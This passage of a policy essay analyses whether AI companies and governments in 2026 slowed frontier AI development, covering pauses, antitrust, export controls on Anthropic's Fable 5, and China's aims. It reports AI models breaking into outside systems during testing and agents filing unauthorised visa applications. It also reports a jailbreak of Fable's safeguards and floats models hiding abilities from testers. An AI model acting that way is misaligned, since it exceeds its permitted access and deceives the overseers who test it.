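All of these agreements would need a way to discover secret training runs. A laboratory like CERN has no means of doing this. The founding countries in MacAskill's proposal would be better placed because some of them make essential chips and chipmaking equipment, so they could track many new chips. However, Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, would not be a founder, and the members could not easily count chips that China made for itself. MacAskill requires countries in good standing to show verifiably that they have not broken the computing limit, but his paper with Hadshar leaves the choice of enforcement mechanisms to future work.

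A ban would need the most reliable inspections, because a state that obeyed it would give up its own work and rely on others to do the same. Large training sites are easier to find than small ones, so inspections would work best while training still needed enormous data centres. Inspectors would also have to know what states had developed before the ban, since a country with stored weights could restart faster than one without them.

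### If a member leaves

Losing the member with the most computing power would be the most dangerous. In MacAskill's plan, half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and an American government could seize those data centres just after the project built AGI. To discourage this, he would encrypt the weights and divide the key so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine founders agreed. Each founder's leaders could also use the kill switches.

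These protections have gaps. Data centres normally have to decrypt a model before they can run it, so dividing the key protects stored copies better than a model already in use. Engineers would also remember how they trained it. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept foreign kill switches on its own territory. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. The allies of the United States could then deny it their share of the computing power, but the United States would keep its own chips and much of the knowledge.

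A joint project needs stronger protection against withdrawal than a ban with no joint project does, especially against withdrawal by its most powerful member. A state that left the project with a copy of AGI might already have won the race, while a state that left the ban would start from roughly where it had stopped, as would its rivals.

### A larger coalition

A joint project led by the United States could end the race at the frontier between its member states and, if it hired a single company, between American companies too. Member governments that feared each other would also have reasons to demand checks, which would make it harder for one leader to seize control than in a purely American project.

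However, the coalition could be worse for China than an American project. MacAskill and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that if AI improved fast enough, the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. Other states might prevent this by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. Those threats would be less effective against a coalition, because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. Fewer countries would also be left to oppose it.

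The allies' resources would lengthen the lead, but they would also give Chinese leaders more to fear. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that excluded countries might steal the project's model weights, cut corners on safety or attack to stop it. They propose offering outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. But the project would make those promises while its rivals could still threaten it, and would have to keep them after it had become strong enough to ignore them.

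## Whether competing companies can slow down without the state

The case for any of these arrangements is weaker if companies can slow down on their own. In Armstrong's model, a leading developer can be only as careful as its lead over the next one allows. The leading American companies are close together, and the events of 2026 broadly fit the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on new AI models without a legal order, but mostly for weeks or a few months, and neither could make its rivals wait.

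### What a delay costs a developer

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still calls the third quarter disappointing, partly because Anthropic's models had lost ground to OpenAI's in practical quality. He expects growth to recover because Anthropic has since released a better model, Claude Opus 5.5. If he is right, a company that falls behind can lose business within months.

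Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers run for years. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. About 80% of that ($414 billion) was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

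An amended filing in November put Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at a larger total of $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The two figures come from different disclosures and are not directly comparable. Of the later total, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn about $67 billion in that time.

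These bills continue during a pause, at about $8 billion every six weeks, but the computers don't have to sit idle. Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing budget for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company also told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. If it delayed a large training run, it could probably sell some of the spare capacity.

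Anthropic could also afford to wait. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share sale on 19 November raised another $81 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders. The greater danger is that after a long pause its model would be worse than its competitors' models, and it would lose the customers who were supposed to pay for the chips.

Anthropic's new shareholders may want faster growth, but they can't easily force the company to speed up. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its work affects. Its leaders therefore have more freedom than most executives to put safety before profit, but this doesn't protect them from a faster rival.

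Falling behind hurts a company more when each model helps build the next one. According to thezvi, Anthropic's business plan depends on using its models this way, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Suppose a new model would double the speed of research. A company that waited 14 days to use it would lose 14 days of progress at the old speed, which it could probably survive. If it waited 90 days, it would lose 90 days of progress, which might be its entire lead over the next American developer.

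### Signs that competition weakens caution

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it expects to have as its models become more capable. Anthropic had previously promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, with an exception if a less careful developer was outpacing it. Under the new version, it promised to pause only if it also had a significant lead.

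This policy is reasonable in one respect. If two companies are level and the more careful one stops, the other reaches the dangerous stage first, and the world may be no safer. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so Anthropic's promise no longer applies when outsiders would most want it to. The change is strong evidence that competition affects safety commitments, because a company that presents itself as unusually careful made its commitment depend on its rivals.

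Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" now that models contribute to its research. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety might not keep up. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. These warnings show that Anthropic's managers see the conflict between speed and safety, but not how they resolve it.

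Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems in connection with testing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The incidents show that precautions were inadequate at several companies. They are weaker evidence that competition was the cause, since a monopoly or a government laboratory could also set up a test badly. Blaming the race would require showing that a company skipped a precaution to keep up with its rivals.

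### The companies that held back

Some companies have also chosen to slow down. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that this came "at a real competitive cost". At the end of September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

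Executives were also calling for the whole industry to slow down. A July letter had used the phrase "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else to act.

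Altman joined the call, and within days he said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, although he added that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the voluntary White House accord that followed did not set a common pace.

Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic used the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

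Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Researchers may still use the model for alignment, security and safety work during the wait, which gives them some time to find any hidden faults before the model helps build its successor. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while it continued testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

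In their essay, published the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. They did not say what OpenAI would do if a rival went ahead with weaker safeguards.

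### How much the pauses prove

These decisions are good evidence that competition doesn't force companies to move as fast as they can. Anthropic even did more alone than its prospectus had suggested. In October, thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

But six weeks may be close to the longest delay the company could accept. Amodei considers it substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. The finished model might be less than six weeks late, however, because smaller research projects continued and could make the later training run more efficient.

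Outsiders also had little way of checking the delay. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knew the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The company probably did move the date, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. But the prospectus did not let a competitor confirm that the training run had stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, that kind of confirmation would make restraint easier to sustain.

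Anthropic's customers noticed little of the pause, because the company had released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the pause, but the price would probably not have risen if they had considered six weeks disastrous. OpenAI may have lost more, because it gave up a planned release as well as training time, but Altman and Brockman did not say how much.

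The companies slowed down at different times. Anthropic announced its training delay about two months after OpenAI's September pause and launched new models in between. Rivals more readily copied steps that delayed them less. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and others follow to attract the same employees and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then usually take more interest in those practices.

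OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access for embedded evaluators. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have the most influence on other companies, which gives them another reason to hurry. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but believes Anthropic's record justifies the approach.

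### Do the proposals protect the leaders?

Critics suspect the largest developers want a slowdown because it would protect them from competition. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of lobbying for rules that apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Frontier models use about 10^27, so the threshold would also cover models trained with a hundredth of that computing. Sacks worries that a small company adapting an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would have to follow the same rules as Anthropic. OhmyNews adds that Amodei published his second essay just as Google was catching up with its new Gemini 4.

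Some of Amodei's proposals would also hurt Anthropic. He wants the law to make developers wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build a more capable one. Companies with the best models would lose the most, since they would have to leave the most powerful assistants unused. But if every company waited equally long, the rule would preserve their ranking, and large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Congress could address much of Sacks's complaint by raising the computing threshold to 10^27, but it would then have to watch for developers that could reach dangerous capabilities with less computing.

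Even if Anthropic's motive is selfish, the delay could make AI safer. The motive matters more when officials decide how to write the rules and whom to exempt, because a company that wants to keep out competitors will prefer rules that are expensive for newcomers but easy for it to follow.

### What a company cannot do alone

A company that stops its own training can't make its competitors stop theirs. Altman and Brockman complain that they are making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They suggest shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). At the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor its models effectively. OpenAI published its own perplexity scores over time to encourage others to use the measure.

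If other developers did the same, a company that was pausing could see sooner whether rivals were pulling ahead, though in Armstrong's model that knowledge can make a race less safe. The scores would not cover models that a developer kept secret, or show how carefully it had trained them. Shared measurements could support an agreement to wait, but someone would still have to inspect the companies, and they would need a reason to keep their word.

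Antitrust law makes it risky for competing companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to train a larger model before March, a court might see two rivals limiting what customers could buy, even if both were sincerely worried about safety. Either company could delay training on its own without breaking that rule.

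Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case from public statements, including Amodei saying that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman saying that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public statements in favour of slowing down don't by themselves prove an agreement, but the lawsuit may make executives reluctant to discuss how long a pause should last.

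AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an exemption.

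Antitrust law may allow more cooperation than this dispute suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have several ways to do safety work together, with different degrees of legal protection. It is less clear whether these ways cover an agreement to delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Companies would probably take much less legal risk by sharing a method for testing models than by agreeing not to train one before a set date, but such an agreement would do more to slow the race.

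An antitrust exemption would allow companies to cooperate but not require them to. Google or Meta could refuse to join an agreement to slow down, or could join and then leave when it had a promising model. The companies in the agreement could threaten to resume their own work, but carrying out that threat would restart the race. A law could bind every company in the country, whether or not it agreed, and officials could punish any company that secretly continued the work.

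Amodei asks for this kind of law, one that would let regulators block commercial releases and the training or use of dangerous models inside a company. The second power would cover activity that rules on release alone miss. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Stopping would remove one developer from the race and might persuade some politicians that the danger was real. But Anthropic's customers would soon move to OpenAI or Google, and many of its researchers would probably follow them.

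## Whether governments slow AI development or speed it up

A law could make every American developer stop at once, which no company can do. But a government has its own reasons to hurry, so officials with that power might not use it for safety. In 2026 the US government briefly delayed new models from two companies, mainly to keep the models from foreign governments and criminals. It did not try to slow AI development.

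### What states and companies lose by coming second

A company can do well in second place. Anthropic, for example, earned $16.8 billion in a quarter when its models had lost ground to OpenAI's. Whether a state can accept second place depends on what it wants from AI, as the judgements in the table illustrate.

| Motive | Can second place satisfy it? |
| --- | --- |
| Profit (companies) | Usually, if the product stays close to the best |
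| Military advantage | No, though a state that can still deter the winner may feel safe |
| Prestige | Rarely |
| Economic growth | Largely, if the country can buy or copy useful AI |
| Winning elections | Depends on whether voters fear defeat more than accidents or lost jobs |
| Duty to protect the public | Yes, unless the winner would threaten the public |

American officials have appealed to several of these motives. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, "We need to stay ahead of them," according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. In November, Trump wrote that he would work with states that wanted to become "RICH" from AI. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) also quotes White House spokesperson Liz Huston, who defended the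 new name for AI by saying that the United States leads the world in the technology.

Governments have a duty to protect the public, which is the main reason to expect them to be more cautious than companies. If an AI killed thousands of people, its developer might go bankrupt, but a government would also have to care about the deaths. However, a government might also consider a Chinese victory a disaster for the public, in which case the same duty would give it a reason to race.

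In a rough calculation, a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of e, the enmity in Armstrong's model. A pause is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than e times the amount it adds to the chance that the rival wins.

Suppose a three-month pause would reduce the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points. A company with a rival one month behind might become 30 points more likely to lose if it paused. Even with an enmity of only 0.4, it would consider that as bad as a 12-point increase in the chance of disaster, so it would carry on. A national project a year ahead of China might become only 5 points more likely to lose if it paused. With an enmity of 0.8, it would consider that as bad as a 4-point increase in the chance of disaster, so it would also carry on. With an enmity of 0.5, the equivalent increase would be 2.5 points, and it would pause.

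These figures are invented, but they show how a government could be more cautious than a company even if it feared defeat more. It would also have to believe the danger was serious. If officials thought the pause would reduce the chance of disaster by just 1 percentage point, they would pause only if their enmity was below 0.2.

### The order that Trump would not sign

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026, but he refused a few hours beforehand. He said he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead [America's lead in AI]" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns (BGR Group, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

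On 2 June, Trump signed a scaled-back version that set up voluntary testing of models up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the classified benchmarks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

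The order deals mainly with cyberattacks. Its aims include strengthening cyber defences and protecting American technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to a summary by House Republicans (House Republican Policy Committee, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A company that took part might release a model a month later than planned, but it could spend that month training the next one.

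### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Anthropic responded to the order by withdrawing both from everyone.

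Documents from both sides confirm that the government caused the suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in a letter to the company that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

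The department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act, requiring it to get a licence before sharing the models with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, nobody had settled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets a reply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

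Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

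Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. On 26 June the department let a group of approved organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

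In this case the government was more cautious than the company, because it stopped the sale of a model that Anthropic considered safe enough to sell. However, Lutnick was concerned about what foreign spies might do with the model, while alignment researchers also worry about what a model might do by itself. The order restricted access to the two finished models but left Anthropic free to train others. Its American employees could apparently have kept using Fable to build Fable's successor, though some research may have slowed because foreign employees lost access.

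The suspension lasted 18 days, about 5% of the one-year lead over China that Trump has claimed. Since training could continue, the lead may not have shrunk. When Lutnick approved Fable's return, he said his office had worked with Anthropic partly to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

### OpenAI's staggered release

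The order against Anthropic could have given OpenAI a large advantage. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had sent similar letters to other developers and who would decide when Anthropic could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

OpenAI also had to wait, though not because of a formal order. On 26 June it announced that customers would need clearance from the US government before using its new GPT-5.6 model (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Two White House offices had raised concerns, and the administration thought a limited release would let intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments got access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

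The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model release, an arrangement that Sam Altman told employees was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). A White House official later denied that the administration had given OpenAI any kind of approval, saying the company did not need permission (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A company that depends on the government's goodwill may still find such a request hard to refuse.

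The government delayed both companies, which reduced the advantage that either gained from the other's delay. But neither could have known in advance what would satisfy officials. Developers have a reason to prepare for a test they can predict, but if they expect a sudden letter instead, they may put more effort into staying on good terms with the White House. The Fable case could also discourage companies from looking for faults, since one report of a bypass led to the withdrawal of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

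### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted fewer limits on the use of the company's models than Anthropic did. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic was still fighting a legal battle in June to stop the Pentagon from using its models for "all lawful purposes", which the firm says would include fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

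This dispute is about how the military may use AI, so it offers little direct evidence of how fast the government wants companies to build it. A defender of the Pentagon could say that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful weapons an army uses. But if a department can replace a supplier that sets limits with one that doesn't, companies have a reason to drop their limits. In a project that the government owned, there would be no supplier that could refuse, so any limits would have to come from Congress, the courts or people inside the project.

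### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slower pace. Trump rejected the idea, and on 29 September six companies signed the voluntary White House accord instead. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it fits on one page and has four parts:

- controls to monitor models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
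- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes faults;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Unlike the June order, the accord deals directly with models that misbehave without anyone misusing them. But if an auditor found that a company could not control its newest model, the company itself would decide whether to stop. The signatories said only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Crowell & Moring note that President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023, when models were much less powerful.

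On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. Its purpose was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology research and the federal personnel office.

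The group adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Sacks, who is sceptical of government control and reportedly helped stop the May order, will lead that study. The group's own report to Trump must also cover the possible harms of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times.

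During tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. After this became public, the group's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan reports. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among them, will design a system for companies to alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Under its charter, the group will reportedly also consider whether the law should require such alerts.

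Clayton told an interviewer that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that officials should stay informed while "not holding people back from making these developments" (MeriTalk, 2026). He said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent another incident. A company can often meet a demand to fix a particular fault without slowing its other work.

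The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November. It targets foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people and companies that commit fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutions could protect the American lead from theft and the public from fraud, but they would not give developers more time to test their models.

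### How much the government slowed

The table separates the dangers that each measure addressed from its effect on developers.

| Measure | Main danger | Compulsory? | Effect on release | Limit on training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June testing order | Cyberattacks | No | Up to 30 days' delay | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controls | Foreign military use | Yes | 18 days off the market | None |
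| GPT-5.6 request | Use by hostile governments and criminals | Not formally | 13 days of restricted access | None |
| White House accord | Loss of control and misuse | No | None required | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents, misuse, espionage | Not yet | None so far | None |
| Justice Department task force | Foreign interference, crime, fraud | Enforces the law | None | None |

The companies did more to slow training than the government did. Anthropic later chose to delay its next large training run by at least six weeks, more than twice as long as the government kept Fable off the market. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

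This is fairly strong evidence that the Trump administration would not deliberately give up much of the American lead to make AI safer. It would probably accept a delay of a few weeks to protect a model from foreign spies. Officials might react differently if a test suggested that a model was deceiving its developers, but in 2026 they responded to misbehaving models by asking for reports and repairs.

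How officials acted in 2026 is weaker evidence about a government project, because they were dealing with companies they did not run and had little formal power over training. The people in charge of a project would see every worrying test result and share the blame for a disaster, but they would also have promised to beat China.

Other American governments might act differently. Some members of the new Congress want a power to order pauses, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times.

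Tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts act out an AGI crisis, can show that two agencies both think they have the authority to stop a training run, or that neither thinks it does. They are much less useful for estimating how often real governments would slow down. The organisers decide how dangerous the AI is and how clearly the players can see the danger, and a player who chooses to race doesn't face the real consequences.

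### What would make caution more likely

A government would be more likely to stop dangerous work if the law set the triggers for a stop in advance. Anthropic, which supports a power to block unsafe releases, objected in June that the government had not followed a transparent process based on technical facts. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass that led to Fable's suspension would get a low score for added ability.

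Congress could write a similar rule for loss of control. For example, if a model hid its abilities from testers, its developer might have to stop using it for research until outside evaluators understood why. Other developers with comparable models would have to run the same test and pause if their models failed it. The rule would have to cover work inside companies as well as sales.

It would also help to separate the people who judge the danger from the people responsible for staying ahead. Clayton has mentioned the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. The Federal Reserve can raise interest rates even when the president wants them low, but the Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. An independent AI agency would still need intelligence about China, which security officials could provide without having the final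 say over whether to resume training.

A company might not report a fault if doing so could get its main product shut down the same day. To encourage reporting, the law could punish companies that hide incidents more heavily than those that report them quickly, and reserve immediate shutdowns for faults that pose a serious danger.

Finally, a government could decide before a crisis how much of its lead it was willing to use for safety work. Suppose intelligence agencies estimated that the United States was between 6 and 12 months ahead. Congress could reserve three months for this work at the most dangerous stage, which would still leave a three-month lead if the lower estimate were correct. Congress would find it harder to agree on those three months after a worrying test, with the size of the lead in dispute.

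## How China would respond to an American government project

The strongest argument against an American national project is that it would make China race harder. That can happen only if China isn't already going as fast as it can, and the evidence so far suggests that it isn't. Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but the government has put more effort into spreading AI through the economy and making chips domestically.

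### What China is aiming for

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the plan aspirational. The plan covered AI in general and set a deadline 13 years away, so it fell well short of an order to build AGI first.

Later policy mostly promotes the use of AI. The State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's guidelines for the current five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, also promote AI Plus. They call for extraordinary measures in semiconductors, machine tools and several other technologies, rather than in AI.

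The China analyst Matt Sheehan argued on the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* that a government that was short of leading chips and wanted its own Manhattan Project probably wouldn't tell local officials all over the country to use AI in health care and manufacturing, as China's has. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that it is hard to call the contest a race, because the United States and China want different things from AI.

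Some Chinese developers are more ambitious than their government's plans. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was committed to AGI and that the company cared only about making its models more intelligent, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Other Chinese companies use the term loosely. ByteDance and Z.ai, for example, sent flowers to the opening of an AGI-themed bar.

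*Mandate of AI* describes a nine-day tour of almost every major Chinese laboratory in spring 2026. Researchers in Silicon Valley often think that the fate of humanity is their responsibility, but the Chinese researchers didn't seem to. A company can still catch up without that sense of mission. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months, down from 12 to 14, while Trump puts it at a year. If the Asia Society's estimate is closer, Chinese companies already limit how long American developers can pause without losing the lead, whatever Beijing intends.

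### What the Chinese state controls

DeepSeek shows how the state's role has grown. According to Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*, the *Financial Times* reported in May 2026 that China's main state semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round with his own money. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which The Wire China had reported was in talks to invest, did so. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) reports that state investors supplied a much larger share of the second round than of the first.

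| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Share of the money from state investors | About 2% | About 27% |
| Largest investors | Liang, about 20 billion yuan | Tencent and the battery maker CATL, about 10 billion yuan each |

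DeepSeek's new investors include China Mobile and China Telecom, two state-owned phone companies, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If the 27% figure is right, state investors put in about 28 billion yuan and got roughly 4.6% of the company, close to the 5% public stake Sam Altman has proposed for American developers.

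DeepSeek gave most outside investors no votes but made an exception for national-level funds, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control and left investors almost no room to negotiate. The Chinese government therefore now has a say in DeepSeek through these funds, but it would need other powers to make the company change course.

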